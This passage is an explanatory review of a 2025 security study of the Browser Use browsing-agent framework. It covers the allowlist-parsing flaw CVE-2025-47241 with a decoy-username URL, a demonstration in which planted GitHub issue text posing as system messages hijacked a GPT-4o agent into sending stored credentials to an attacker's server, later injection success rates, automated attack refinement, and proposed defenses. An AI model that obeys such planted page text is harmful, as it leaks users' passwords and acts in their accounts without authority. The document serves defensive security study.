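# "The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents": The 2025 Security Analysis of Browser Use

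## How Browser Use works and what the study examined

A browsing agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read web pages and choose what to click, what to type and where to navigate. It completes tasks for a user, such as booking a flight, comparing prices or copying figures from an online account. Magnus Müller and Gregor Zunic first released Browser Use, an open-source framework for building these agents, in November 2024. People often let agents work inside their own accounts, so anyone who gains control of an agent can act as the user in those accounts.

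*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, by Mykyta Mudryi, Markiyan Chaklosh and Grzegorz Marcin Wójcik, analyses the security of Browser Use and is dated 19 May 2025. Mudryi and Chaklosh, who contributed equally, belong to the research outfit ARIMLABS.AI. Mudryi also lists the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and Chaklosh the University of the National Education Commission in Kraków. Wójcik lists the Polish-Japanese Academy and Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin.

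"The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents" examines what makes open-source agents such as Browser Use susceptible to hostile text in the material they read, and whether the design choices behind browsing agents create weaknesses of their own. It also examines how each component of an agent contributes to attacks such as password theft, and how much existing defenses reduce the success of such attacks in realistic use.

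Mudryi and colleagues relied mainly on a threat model and a white-box analysis of Browser Use version 0.1.44 for the first three questions. A white-box analysis is a security review by people who can read the source code. In it, they found two vulnerabilities: a faulty check on which websites an agent may visit, and a way to steal stored passwords through text on a web page. For the fourth question, they surveyed the literature and did not measure any defenses themselves.

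### One cycle of a browsing agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to an online shop and report whether an order has shipped. The agent's code opens the login page in a real browser and converts it into a form the model can read. The code can extract text from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or take a screenshot and have a vision model find the buttons and fields. Browser Use relies mainly on the DOM. For the login page, it produces a short list containing a username field, a password field, a "Log in" button, and any other text the shop has put there.

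The code then assembles a prompt, the full text that it sends to the model. In version 0.1.44, the prompt contained the model's role and the rules for its replies, the actions available to it, the user's task, the current address and open tabs, and the text of the page between a start marker and an end marker. A placeholder such as x_password replaced the user's real password, which remained in a table on the user's side.

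The model replies in JSON, a structured text format that a program can parse reliably. The reply lists the actions to take: type x_username into the first field, type x_password into the second, and click the button. The agent's code parses the reply, replaces the placeholders with the real values and carries out the actions in the browser. When the shop's account page loads, the code extracts its text and starts the cycle again with a new prompt. The cycle ends when the model returns an action called "done".

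Since version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model no longer has to pick from a fixed set of actions, as it did in 2025. According to *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026), the model writes short pieces of Python code, a persistent Python session runs them against the browser, and the output goes back to the model. The loop is the same, but the model can do much more in each turn.

In either version, the model receives the developer's rules, the user's task and the web page's words as one stream of text. It has to infer from wording and layout which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. The markers around the page are also just text. Nothing in version 0.1.44 stopped the model from following an instruction placed between them, and the base prompt did not warn against this.

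Prompt injection exploits this with text, placed on a web page or in other material a model reads, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. On the shop's login page, it could be a line telling the agent that the task has changed and that it should enter the password at another address. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or a flaw in the browser, only a way to put text on a page the agent will read. Many pages show text that anyone can submit, such as product reviews, forum posts, or bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the paper used for its demonstration. A browsing agent that follows such text can click, type and submit forms, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

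Mudryi and colleagues argue that the layout of the prompt made matters worse. They cite *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, which found that language models attend more to the beginning and end of a long prompt than to its middle, and they say the page text comes at the end. However, the user's task comes last in their list of the prompt's parts, while the page comes last in their sample template. They also do not report trying the same attack with the page text moved, so their point about position is a plausible guess. The case against the shared stream does not depend on it, since a model can obey a planted instruction anywhere in the prompt.

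### Why the authors chose Browser Use

"The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents" examines Browser Use mainly because its source code was available to read. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, two well-known alternatives in early 2025, were closed products. Browser Use was also popular, with over 60,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on GitHub. It had the highest score in the paper's table of results on WebVoyager, a test of everyday tasks on 15 live websites, with a reported success rate of 89.1% against 87% for Operator.

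The project has remained popular, with Star History's *browser-use/browser-use* (2026) putting its star count at 93,900 on 15 May 2026. The 89.1% success rate deserves less trust, as it is the company's own figure. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reported it for 586 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, after removing 55 tasks and moving outdated travel dates forward. An automatic judge marked the runs, and the team then manually rechecked those marked "failed" or "unknown". Zunic describes no such recheck of the successes, so the corrections probably favored the agent.

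Outside testers got much lower numbers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks across 136 websites, and had people judge every run. Browser Use completed 30.0% of the tasks and Operator 61.3%. They also found out why WebVoyager flatters: a crude agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, tightened the vaguer WebVoyager tasks, replaced some of the easy ones and measured Operator at 68.6%. (Most of them work at Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.)

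The company has since improved its product. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports a score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web, but that score is for the hosted cloud agent, not the open-source library, and the company built the judge itself. The earlier score of 89.1% ranks sixth on Steel's *WebVoyager* leaderboard.

Browser Use is still a reasonable subject for a security review, where open code and a large number of users matter more than a leaderboard rank. But in early 2025 the framework was probably not the technical leader the authors took it for, and that matters when they generalize from it to other agents.

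Browser Use's safety had also received little outside scrutiny. Its entry in the AI Agent Index, a public survey of AI agents, lists "none found" for technical guardrails, safety evaluations and third-party testing. The entry also lists "none found" for reported vulnerabilities, even though the website-check flaw was given a CVE number in 2025, which places it in the public register of known software vulnerabilities. The "none found" results may therefore partly reflect a limited search.

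### The threat model and its 32 threats

A threat model is a systematic account of what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen and what harm it could cause. Mudryi and colleagues based theirs on MAESTRO, a framework published three months earlier by Huang (2025) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. The researchers trace a single malicious string through all seven to show how the layers depend on one another. The table lists the layers in the order the string passes through them.

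| Layer | What it covers in a browsing agent | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Data operations | Page text, screenshots, cookies, stored memory | The string enters with the text of a page |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model and any vision model | The string overrides the model's constraints |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The loop, the prompt templates, the list of actions | The framework issues hostile actions |
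| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The browser, its container, the network | The browser executes them, with a chance to alter cookies or exploit a weak container |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, screenshots, performance data | False or excessive entries hide the attack |
| 6. Security and compliance | Stored passwords, lists of permitted sites, filters | Stolen cookies or keys open further accounts |
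| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents and shared knowledge bases | The hijacked agent passes on false information or tasks |

The string can also start at layer 7, for example in a memory that several agents share.

This chain is a useful overview, but some of its links are stronger than others. The steps from page to model to action are prompt injection. Each later step also requires a hole in the container that separates the browser from the rest of the machine, a way to tamper with the logs, or other agents that trust this one. The paper's demonstration involves page text, a hijacked model, a browser that carries out its commands, and the credentials at stake. It doesn't include a container escape, a forged log, or a second agent.

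The paper does not use STRIDE, Microsoft's older checklist of threats, because it describes STRIDE-based methods as focused on attacks against machine learning itself, such as poisoned training data. This is a little odd, since Huang makes nearly the opposite criticism, that STRIDE covers general security and lacks the scope for such attacks. The paper's description probably refers to a 2022 adaptation of STRIDE to machine learning, which it cites. The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2*, which has ten layers, for open review in June 2026.

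An appendix to the paper sorts 32 threats by layer and rates six of them critical, ten high, thirteen medium and three low. Each rating combines an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed in a typical deployment with an estimate of the harm. The paper gives no numbers for either estimate, so another reviewer could reasonably reach different ratings.

The entries vary widely. In "DOM poisoning", rated critical, an attacker on the network rewrites a login page so that the agent sends the user's password to the attacker's site. "Infinite-step or looping plans", rated high, requires no attacker. In the paper's example, the agent keeps clicking a dead "Load more" button until it has used up its quota of paid model calls. "Remote debug port exposure", rated low, is an ordinary infrastructure problem in which an outsider connects to a port that the browser keeps open for developers and captures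 the login codes on the agent's screen. The harm could be severe, so the rating presumably reflects a low estimate of likelihood. A milder form of this exposure exists in the current version, 1.0.8. Zunic warns that, with some local browser settings, it opens a debugging port without a password, which other users of the same machine can reach.

The 32 threats are scenarios rather than a count of defects found in Browser Use. "The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents" demonstrates only two vulnerabilities, the faulty website check and the password theft.

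### Do the findings carry over to closed agents?

Mudryi and colleagues argue that their two findings are likely to have practical relevance for many proprietary agents, because these "follow similar architectural patterns and design decisions". They mention a security evaluation of several agents but give results only for Browser Use. They report no attack on a closed agent, so their claim rests on a presumed similarity of design.

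Other passages in the paper weaken that presumption. The paper acknowledges that it cannot describe the exact architecture of closed agents. From published papers and product demonstrations, it infers that Operator and Computer Use read pages with smaller specialized models, whereas Browser Use combines reading, reasoning and planning in one step. OpenAI also gave Operator a second model that watches for suspicious behavior and can pause the task. The study found no comparable defense in Browser Use.

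A shared overall design is weak evidence that another company's agent has the same flaw as Browser Use's website check. The flaw is in a few lines of Python that misread certain web addresses, and another agent would have it only if its programmers had made a similar mistake.

The claim is much more plausible for prompt injection. Any agent whose model takes instructions as text and also reads text from strangers has the weakness in principle, including an agent that works from screenshots, since it still reads the words in them. How often an attack succeeds depends on how the developer trained the model, what monitoring is in place and what the agent may do without the user's approval. Mudryi and colleagues used GPT-4o for their demonstration and report no success rate even for Browser Use, so their work offers no basis for estimating one for Operator.

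## The flaw in the website allowlist

The faulty website check, CVE-2025-47241, is in the code that decides which addresses a Browser Use agent may open. A developer can use the `allowed_domains` setting to create an allowlist of domains the agent may visit. A company might list only its own shop, so that an agent checking orders cannot open other sites. Mudryi and colleagues suspect that Browser Use's developers intended the list to help protect stored passwords by keeping a hijacked agent away from hostile sites, but found no code connecting the list to the password handling.

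### How the check misread an address

The part of a web address between `https://` and the next slash is called the authority. It is usually just a domain, such as `example.com`, but it can also include a port number and userinfo. The port number comes after the domain and a colon, and selects one service on the machine. Userinfo is a username and password placed before an @ sign, and it doesn't affect where the browser connects.

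The standard example of the flaw is `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), a public database's copy of the security advisory. Here the username is `example.com` and the password is `pass`. The destination is port 8080 on `localhost`, the machine the browser itself runs on. If the allowlist contains only `example.com`, the check in version 0.1.44 goes as follows:

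1. The code looks for an allowlist, finds one and continues.
2. It splits the address with Python's standard `urlparse` function and takes the whole authority in lower case: `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.
3. It finds a colon, cuts the text at the first one and keeps the left side: `example.com`. A comment in the code gives the purpose of this step as removing the port number.
4. It compares the result with each entry on the list, and accepts it if it equals the entry or ends with a dot followed by the entry. `example.com` equals `example.com`, so the code allows the address.

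The browser then receives the original address, not the shortened text, and connects to `localhost`.

Cutting the address at the first colon works for `example.com:8443`, where that colon introduces the port. If the address starts with a username and password, the first colon separates those two, so the code keeps only the username. The table shows how the same steps treat other addresses when only `example.com` is on the list.

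| Authority | Text the code compares | Result in 0.1.44 | Real destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com:8443` | `example.com` | Allowed | `example.com` |
| `example.com:pass@localhost:8080` | `example.com` | Allowed | `localhost` |
| `example.com@malicious.com` | `example.com@malicious.com` | Refused | `malicious.com` |
| `user:password@example.com` | `user` | Refused | `example.com` |

The third address is a simpler decoy that failed only because it has no colon, so the code compared the whole authority, which neither equals `example.com` nor ends in `.example.com`. The old check wrongly refused the fourth address, a genuine login to a permitted site.

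### What the flaw exposed

An attacker could use a decoy username to send the agent to any public website, including one the attacker runs. They could also send it to services on `localhost` or a company's internal network, such as an administration panel that outsiders cannot reach. Getting another machine to make such requests is called server-side request forgery. According to OSV, an attacker could also probe the internal network to find out which services are running.

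The attacker still has to know or guess a domain on the allowlist and get the agent to open the address, through a link or prompt injection. If the allowlist has worked so far, the agent has read only permitted pages, so the attacker needs a way to write on one of them. For example, they could post a product review that contains the address, with the shop's own domain as the decoy.

Mudryi and colleagues argue that an attacker could combine the flaw with prompt injection to take over an agent completely. Their proof of concept is a one-entry allowlist and the crafted address. They report no run in which a web page led a model to open that address, so they showed that the check has an error but not how often an attack using it would succeed.

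### Unsafe defaults

The paper describes the restriction as "deny-by-default", meaning that the agent may visit only listed domains, but this is true only once a developer has set a list. The function printed in the paper begins by allowing every address when there is no list, and according to an older edition of Browser Use's *Browser Settings*, no list was set by default. An empty list had the same effect because Python treats it as false, so a developer who passed one to block everything would have blocked nothing. The parsing flaw made no difference to users who had never set `allowed_domains`, because their agents could already open any address.

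The advisory's code listing also shows a setting called `disable_security` switched on by default, but the advisory does not comment on it. The older Browser Use documentation gives the same default. It says the setting could fix problems with cross-site iframes, which are pages from one site embedded in another, but advises caution on untrusted websites.

A later copy of the Browser Use code groups seven browser switches under this setting. According to Grafana's documentation for a browser-testing tool, one of them disables the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps a script on one site from reading another site's data. Others stop the browser from running sites in separate processes and make it ignore invalid security certificates. Version 0.1.44 may have used a slightly different set.

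This was potentially a worse problem than the parsing flaw. A later edition of Browser Use's *Browser Settings* warns that visiting one untrusted address in this mode can immediately compromise all the cookies in the browser profile. Cookies keep a user logged in, so a thief can often use them to enter an account without the password. With the setting on, an effective allowlist was one of the few things keeping a logged-in agent away from such an address, and the decoy username bypassed it. The setting is now off by default.

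### Disclosure and repair

The public register published CVE-2025-47241 on 3 May 2025. The developer pirate merged a fix into the project the same day, in *fix security issue with url parsing*. The advisory entered GitHub's database on 5 May, two weeks before the paper's date. Safety's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) reproduces the release notes for version 0.1.45, which include the fix.

The new code compares only the hostname, which Python's parser returns without the userinfo or port. The hostname in the advisory's example is `localhost`, which is not on the list, so the code refuses the URL.

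pirate added tests for four decoys, all with `malicious.com` as the real destination. In the first, `example.com` is a username followed by a password, as in the advisory. In the second it is a username alone, and the other two add an encoded space or an encoded colon to the username. Only the first would have passed the old check, since the others contain no literal colon. The extra tests are still useful, because a later rewrite that decoded the address too early could bring the problem back. A fifth test confirms that a genuine login to `example.com` works. The pull request says such logins "still work", although the old code would have refused that one.

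### Why the severity scores are 9.3 and 4.0

The GitHub advisory and the paper both give the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE register, gave it 4.0, which is medium. CVSS scores combine ratings of how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. MITRE's ratings, recorded in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), match GitHub's on only four of the eight components: the attack comes over a network, requires no account, requires no user action and affects more than the vulnerable program itself.

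| Component | GitHub (9.3) | MITRE (4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | Low | High |
| Confidentiality: exposure of data | High | None |
| Integrity: unauthorized changes | None | Low |
| Availability: disruption of service | Low | None |

The different ratings for attack complexity account for about 1.8 points of the gap between GitHub's and MITRE's scores. Under the CVSS formula, GitHub's score would be 7.5 if it had rated complexity high and changed nothing else, and MITRE's would be 5.8 if it had rated complexity low. Most of the remaining gap comes from the confidentiality ratings.

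MITRE seems right to rate the attack complexity as high, since the attacker has to know a permitted domain and get the agent to open the address. Its rating of "none" for confidentiality is harder to defend, because an agent that opens an internal page can read it. But GitHub's "high" depends on the page holding something sensitive and on the attacker being able to retrieve it, and the flaw alone doesn't give the attacker a way to do that. High complexity with low ratings for confidentiality and integrity would give a score of 5.4. The score could reasonably be higher for an agent running inside a company network and lower for one on an isolated machine.

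The matching scores from GitHub and the authors are probably not independent, because the advisory rests on the authors' review. The assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is also in OpenCVE and is closer to MITRE's. CISA rated the technical impact as partial and judged that an attacker could not readily automate the attack.

Databases still list both scores. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 4.0 in *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), while OSV lists 9.3 in *PYSEC 2026 300* (June 2026). The flaw therefore looks more urgent to a developer who checks OSV.

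### The allowlist in late 2026

Browser Use has since made the matching rules stricter. In version 0.1.44, the entry `example.com` also allowed every subdomain, such as `mail.example.com`. According to *All Parameters*, Browser Use's official settings list, the same entry now matches only `https://example.com`. A developer who wants to include subdomains has to write `*.example.com`, and `http*://example.com` covers both HTTP and HTTPS. Patterns such as `example.*` are not valid, presumably because anyone could register the same name under another ending.

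Subdomains can be risky even when one company owns them all. In its later *Browser Settings*, Browser Use gives the example of `useruploads.example.com`, where strangers might be able to publish files. It recommends listing each permitted domain explicitly.

A newer setting, `prohibited_domains`, blocks particular sites and leaves the rest open. If a developer sets both lists, the allowlist takes precedence. The October 2026 Browser Use documentation has the same rules.

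For lists of 100 or more domains, the library switches to a faster lookup that ignores patterns. This should do little harm on an allowlist, since the agent is only blocked from sites the pattern was meant to allow. On a prohibited list of that length, though, an entry such as `*.example.net` would apparently block nothing.

In a copy of the code from before `prohibited_domains` existed, Browser Use checks an address before the agent navigates to it and cancels the visit if the address is not on the allowlist. It checks again after the page loads, in case a permitted site has redirected the browser, and it checks the address of every new tab. If either of these later checks fails, it tries to close the tab. Closing the tab keeps the agent from working on the forbidden site, but the browser may already have contacted that site, and any data sent in that request cannot be retrieved.

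The same copy has a weakness similar to the original one. The code compares hostnames when an entry is only a domain, but when an entry includes `https://`, it checks only whether the address begins with that entry. An entry of `https://example.com` would therefore allow `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`. The accompanying tests from Browser Use cover decoys against bare domains and wildcard patterns, but not against entries of this kind. The current code may well differ, since the copy lacks some patterns in the October documentation. Developers on older versions can avoid the problem by listing bare domains.

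Since version 1.0, agents have written Python code, which can also send requests without the browser. A check on browser navigation would not catch those requests.

### Page navigation and network traffic

`allowed_domains` controls only which pages the agent opens, so even a perfect check would miss most of the browser's traffic. An open page loads images, scripts and embedded frames, often from other companies' servers, and its scripts can send data in the background. A malicious script on a permitted page could send the page's contents to an attacker while the address bar still showed the permitted site.

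Allowlists in other products cover different things. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, says its allowlist covers only the main page, not frames, images, scripts or background requests. The allowlist in agent-browser, a command-line tool, also covers those requests and the live connections pages can hold open. This is safer but harder to set up, since many pages break unless the developer also lists the outside servers they depend on. For Chrome's built-in agent, Google also keeps the model from seeing the content of embedded frames from sites that are not on the agent's list.

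Fully controlling network traffic requires a barrier outside the agent's own code. OpenClaw, another agent project, warns that its browser checks are "not a network firewall" and miss some redirects, background traffic and first requests from pop-up windows. It recommends an isolated environment or a proxy, which is a server that all traffic must pass through and that can block forbidden destinations.

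A firewall would also have limited the damage from CVE-2025-47241. It acts on the connection the browser tries to open, so a decoy username has no effect on it. If its rules had blocked the browser from reaching internal services, the advisory's example would have failed even in version 0.1.44.

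## Stealing stored passwords through a web page

The password theft exploits the placeholders that keep real passwords out of the model's prompt. These placeholders were working as Browser Use's developers intended, and the theft doesn't depend on the faulty website check or a malformed address.

### How placeholders work and where they fail

A developer who wants an agent to log in somewhere gives Browser Use a table called `sensitive_data`. The table pairs made-up names with real values, such as `x_password` with the actual password. Mudryi and colleagues describe how the agent uses it:

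1. The code puts only the names in the prompt and shows the model the tags that go around a name.
2. To fill in a password field, the model replies with an action that types the tagged name.
3. The code finds the tags in the reply, looks up the name and puts the real value in its place before the browser types it.

Using a placeholder keeps the password from the company that runs the model, which is useful when the model is on someone else's servers. It does little to control where the password ends up. Mudryi and colleagues describe no check in step 3 on which site is open, so an attacker only has to get the model to type `x_password` into a page the attacker controls. The agent's own code then supplies the real password, which the model never needs to know.

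Placeholders might even make the theft easier. A model trained to protect passwords receives only a harmless name, so it may not detect that it is revealing a password. The paper does not test this, but it notes that even without an attacker, a model can pick the wrong name and send one service's password to another.

### The demonstration on GitHub

Mudryi and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4o a dummy username and password. They told it to open one of their own GitHub repositories and read each issue there, including its full description. One issue contained the planted text.

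The text imitated the system messages that carry a developer's rules. It told the model to drop its task, go to a server run by the researchers, collect every tagged name in the prompt and submit them as one string. It also told the model to reply in valid JSON and to finish with the "done" action afterwards. The text requested only the names, which the model had, because the code would replace them with the real values.

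The delivery route is realistic, but other parts of the setup favored the attacker. The user sent the agent straight to the hostile page and told it to open the issue. The agent also had credentials it didn't need, because reading public issues requires no login. Loading passwords only for tasks that needed them would have prevented the theft in this test.

The paper prints the script and the planted text but doesn't report the number of runs, the success rate or any comparison between models. It shows that the theft was possible with GPT-4o, but not how reliably it worked.

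"The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents" rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, which is high, but does not give the component ratings. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that only exposes data can score at most 8.6. The 8.8 must therefore include some other harm, presumably what a thief could do in the victim's accounts.

The password theft has no CVE number, and the paper does not explain why. One plausible reason is that no line of code is obviously faulty. The lookup works as designed, and the tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text comes from the model. The paper names the version that fixed the website check but no version that fixed the password theft.

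### Does page text at the end of the prompt get extra attention?

Mudryi and colleagues partly blame the order of the prompt, citing *Lost in the Middle*, but Liu and colleagues tested something different in that paper. They gave models a set of documents, one of which held the answer to a question, and changed that document's position. The models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end.

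That result is about finding a fact in a long text. A model could find a planted instruction easily and still ignore it.

The paper's argument implies that the attacker has the advantage if the web page comes last in the prompt, and that the user does if the user's task comes last. The paper describes the prompt both ways, so its argument leads to opposite predictions.

Mudryi and colleagues also blame the base prompt for not warning the model about instructions in web pages. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested such warnings on purpose-built websites, without Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran 24 episodes under four system prompts. One prompt told the model to follow any instructions on the page, and another told it that all page content was untrusted. No attack succeeded under any of the four prompts, and Saban concludes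 that the resistance comes from the models' training.

That seems right for those attacks and models. But when every attack fails under every prompt, the test can't show how much a warning would help against an attack that works, such as the one on GPT-4o.

### What a working allowlist would have stopped

The demonstration script set no `allowed_domains`, so the agent could visit any site. If the list had contained only `github.com`, the planted text would have failed as written, even in version 0.1.44, because the attacker's server was not on the list. The attacker could then have combined the two flaws by disguising the server's address with a decoy username. Version 0.1.45 blocked this bypass.

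The planted text would still have reached the model, because it was on GitHub. An attacker could have asked the agent to do something the allowlist permits, such as posting the placeholder names in a comment under the issue. The code would presumably have replaced the names with the real values, leaving the password on a public page. The agent would have to be logged in to GitHub, which is likely if the stored password is for GitHub. Mudryi and colleagues did not test this variant. An allowlist reduces the number of sites a password can be sent to, but the agent can still leak it on any permitted site where it can publish text.

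The two flaws are easy to confuse, and Mudryi did so in a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News that attributed agent hijacking to CVE-2025-47241. The CVE covers only the website check. Prompt injection hijacks the agent, and the demonstration did this without the parsing error. The paper could cause the same confusion because it mentions "full agent hijacking" in its account of the CVE. A developer who upgraded to version 0.1.45 because of the CVE could easily have believed that the upgrade also fixed the password theft.

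### Later attacks on Browser Use

The paper gives no success rates for its attacks, but other studies began to report them a month later. For *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel website, posted hostile instructions in its visitor comments and gave agents ordinary tasks such as summarizing a page. They tested four agents, including Browser Use, which they ran with several models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, repeating each attack 20 times per model.

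Attacks that stopped the agent's task or sent the agent to another site worked 90–100% of the time, and attacks that stole a local file or posted on social media worked 80–100%. In one demonstration, Browser Use was supposed to summarize a page but opened the computer's hosts file, a list of network names, and submitted its contents to the attacker's server.

Most of the planted text was disguised as helpful advice, such as a notice that the page was out of date and a better version was elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues also found that GPT-4o responded particularly well to text labelled as a system note. Mudryi and colleagues had used a similar disguise on GPT-4o, so their demonstration probably wasn't a fluke.

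The percentages are imprecise. With 20 trials, 16 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%, and the researchers sometimes reworded the harder attacks slightly. They also did not test placeholders. They demonstrated password theft on Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser. The agent unmasked a Facebook password that the browser had filled in.

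Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, tested an attack closer to the placeholder theft. They copied 80 real web pages and added a popup to each that presented logging in as necessary and led to a fake login page. They ran Browser Use on 1,175 ordinary tasks with four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). On average, the agent clicked the fake login in 93% of tasks and typed private information into the form in 86%. The attack succeeded on every page against every model within nine attempts, although it was written without knowledge of the user's task or the model.

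GPT-4o often clicked the fake login but completed the form less consistently. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed it. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models were easier to exploit because they were better at finishing tasks and treated the login as one more step. The attack also worked on other frameworks. With GPT-4o, its average success rate across Browser Use and two others was 79%.

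The experiment measured how readily a model fills in a fake form, which the placeholder theft depends on. It did not involve placeholders, because these agents had the private information in their prompts. The attacker also controlled the whole page, a stronger position than that of someone posting a GitHub issue.

Saban got nearly the opposite result with newer models. Hand-written attacks, including attempts to phish for credentials, succeeded in none of 140 multi-step episodes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though their true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The count excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Two attacks had halted the agent on that task. An automated search for better wording, with up to five tries per attack, also failed. These results come from another test system, but they are relevant to Browser Use because developers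 who use it choose which model to run.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed planted text and then with up to 64 attempts per task to find wording that worked. The fixed text succeeded in 0.5–4% of tasks. Revising the text raised the rate to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five.

Some of those attacks only had to alter the agent's answer. For attacks that had to change something in an application, the rate was 8% for Sonnet 5, 29% for GPT-5.5 and 59–91% for the rest. Submitting a password to a hostile site is probably closer to the second kind, so these lower figures may be the better guide.

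The exact text that worked on GPT-4o in 2025 would therefore probably fail against a strong current model, but an attacker who kept revising it would have a much better chance. Browser Use's code is open, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automated such practice. It runs an agent on a harmless task, finds the parts of the page that are most prominent to the agent, writes hostile text for them and revises the text after each failure. It found 44 attacks on four web applications, using three models and two agent frameworks. One was a phishing attack tailored to the agent.

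### How Browser Use handles passwords now

When Shapira and colleagues reported their attacks, Browser Use acknowledged that protection requires several layers, such as domain allowlists and accounts with limited privileges. It still uses placeholders, but developers can now restrict credentials to particular sites by listing them under domain patterns, according to *Sensitive Data*, the guide for its open-source library. A password listed only under `https://example.com` should be unavailable on an attacker's server, which would have stopped the GitHub demonstration.

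This protection is optional. The guide's sample code makes the credentials available on every website and shows the per-domain version only as a commented-out alternative. A developer who copies the sample unchanged and does not follow the guide's advice to set `allowed_domains` is about as exposed as the agent in the 2025 test.

Browser Use also advises developers to turn off screenshots when an agent handles secrets. The code removes known passwords from the text it sends to the model, but this filter can't remove a password visible in a screenshot. Without screenshots, the agent has to work from the page's text and structure alone.

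The guide recommends using saved login cookies instead of passwords where possible. The agent then has no password to type into a fake form, but it is still logged in if an attacker hijacks it.

Browser Use's hosted service has stricter controls. Developers give each credential a placeholder alias and list the hostnames where the agent may type the credential. The service checks both the frame containing the field and the surrounding page against this list, so if a shop embeds another company's payment form, the developer has to list that company's hostname too. The list does not restrict navigation, so a hijacked agent can still visit an attacker's site, but the service should refuse to type the password there.

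The hostname check leaves gaps. A listed hostname covers its subdomains, unlike an entry in the open-source allowlist, so a password for `example.com` could go to a subdomain where strangers publish files. The documentation also mentions no check on the type of field, so a password could apparently go into a comment box on a permitted site, a kind of leak that an allowlist cannot stop.

Browser Use warns that aliases "do not guarantee that the agent cannot see the value". Once the agent has typed a password, the page can read it, and so can the agent if it has access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for controlling the browser. A hijacked agent could type the password into the real login page, read it back from the field and send it elsewhere. This has probably become easier in the open-source library since version 1.0, because the model now writes its own code to control the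 browser.

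## The proposed layers of defense and how they have held up

Mudryi and colleagues propose twelve defenses for browsing agents but tested none of them on Browser Use. Their fourth research question asked how well existing defenses work, so they could answer it only from the literature. The two success rates they quote come from tests that did not involve a web browser.

### The twelve measures

Six of the measures are meant to stop planted text from taking control of an agent, and the other six are meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

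| Aim | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Keep attacks out | Marking off untrusted text | Markers surround the page text, or a safety reminder follows it |
| | Paraphrasing | Software rewords incoming text to break up planted commands |
| | Detection | A second model scans the text for injections |
| | Training and prompting | Developers teach the model to treat page text as data |
| | Planner and executor separation | The part that chooses the steps never reads untrusted text |
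| | Formal rule checks | Code compares each proposed action with written rules |
| Limit the damage | Session reset | The agent clears its memory after a suspected attack |
| | Information flow control | Rules track where data came from and where it may go |
| | Memory inspection | A scan looks for planted text in the agent's stored memory |
| | Logging and throttling | A monitor records actions and slows or pauses suspicious ones |
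| | Safe mode | After a suspected attack, the agent may only read |
| | Repeated testing | Developers attack the agent, fix it and keep each attack as a test |

Several of these measures overlap. Separation is a form of information flow control, and the paper takes its main example of such control and its formal rule checks from the same work. Session reset and safe mode depend on detecting the attack first. Mudryi and colleagues acknowledge that marking off text is usually insufficient and that new attacks can evade detectors. Separation and rule checks are more promising because they can work even when an attack goes undetected.

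### Separating the planner from the executor

The paper's model for separation is the "f-secure" (flow-secure) design of Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. It has three parts:

- The **planner** is a language model. It receives the user's request, the steps taken so far and any results that come from trusted sources. It chooses the next step and names the tool to run and the data to use. It can refer to untrusted data as, for example, "the output of step 1" without seeing it.
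- The **executor** is ordinary code. It receives one step, runs the named tool on the named data and returns the result. The tool can be a separate language model, for example one that summarizes a document.
- The **security monitor** labels every result as trusted or untrusted and decides whether the planner may read it. A result counts as trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted.

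Suppose a user asks an agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wants all the budgets sent to another address. The monitor shows the planner only the coworkers' emails. The planner sees the $1,024 budget and notifies the manager.

Wu and colleagues state the guarantee formally. Let *q* be the user's request and *π* a sequence of steps. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two versions of all the information the agent can reach, with identical trusted parts and any differences at all in the untrusted parts. Then:

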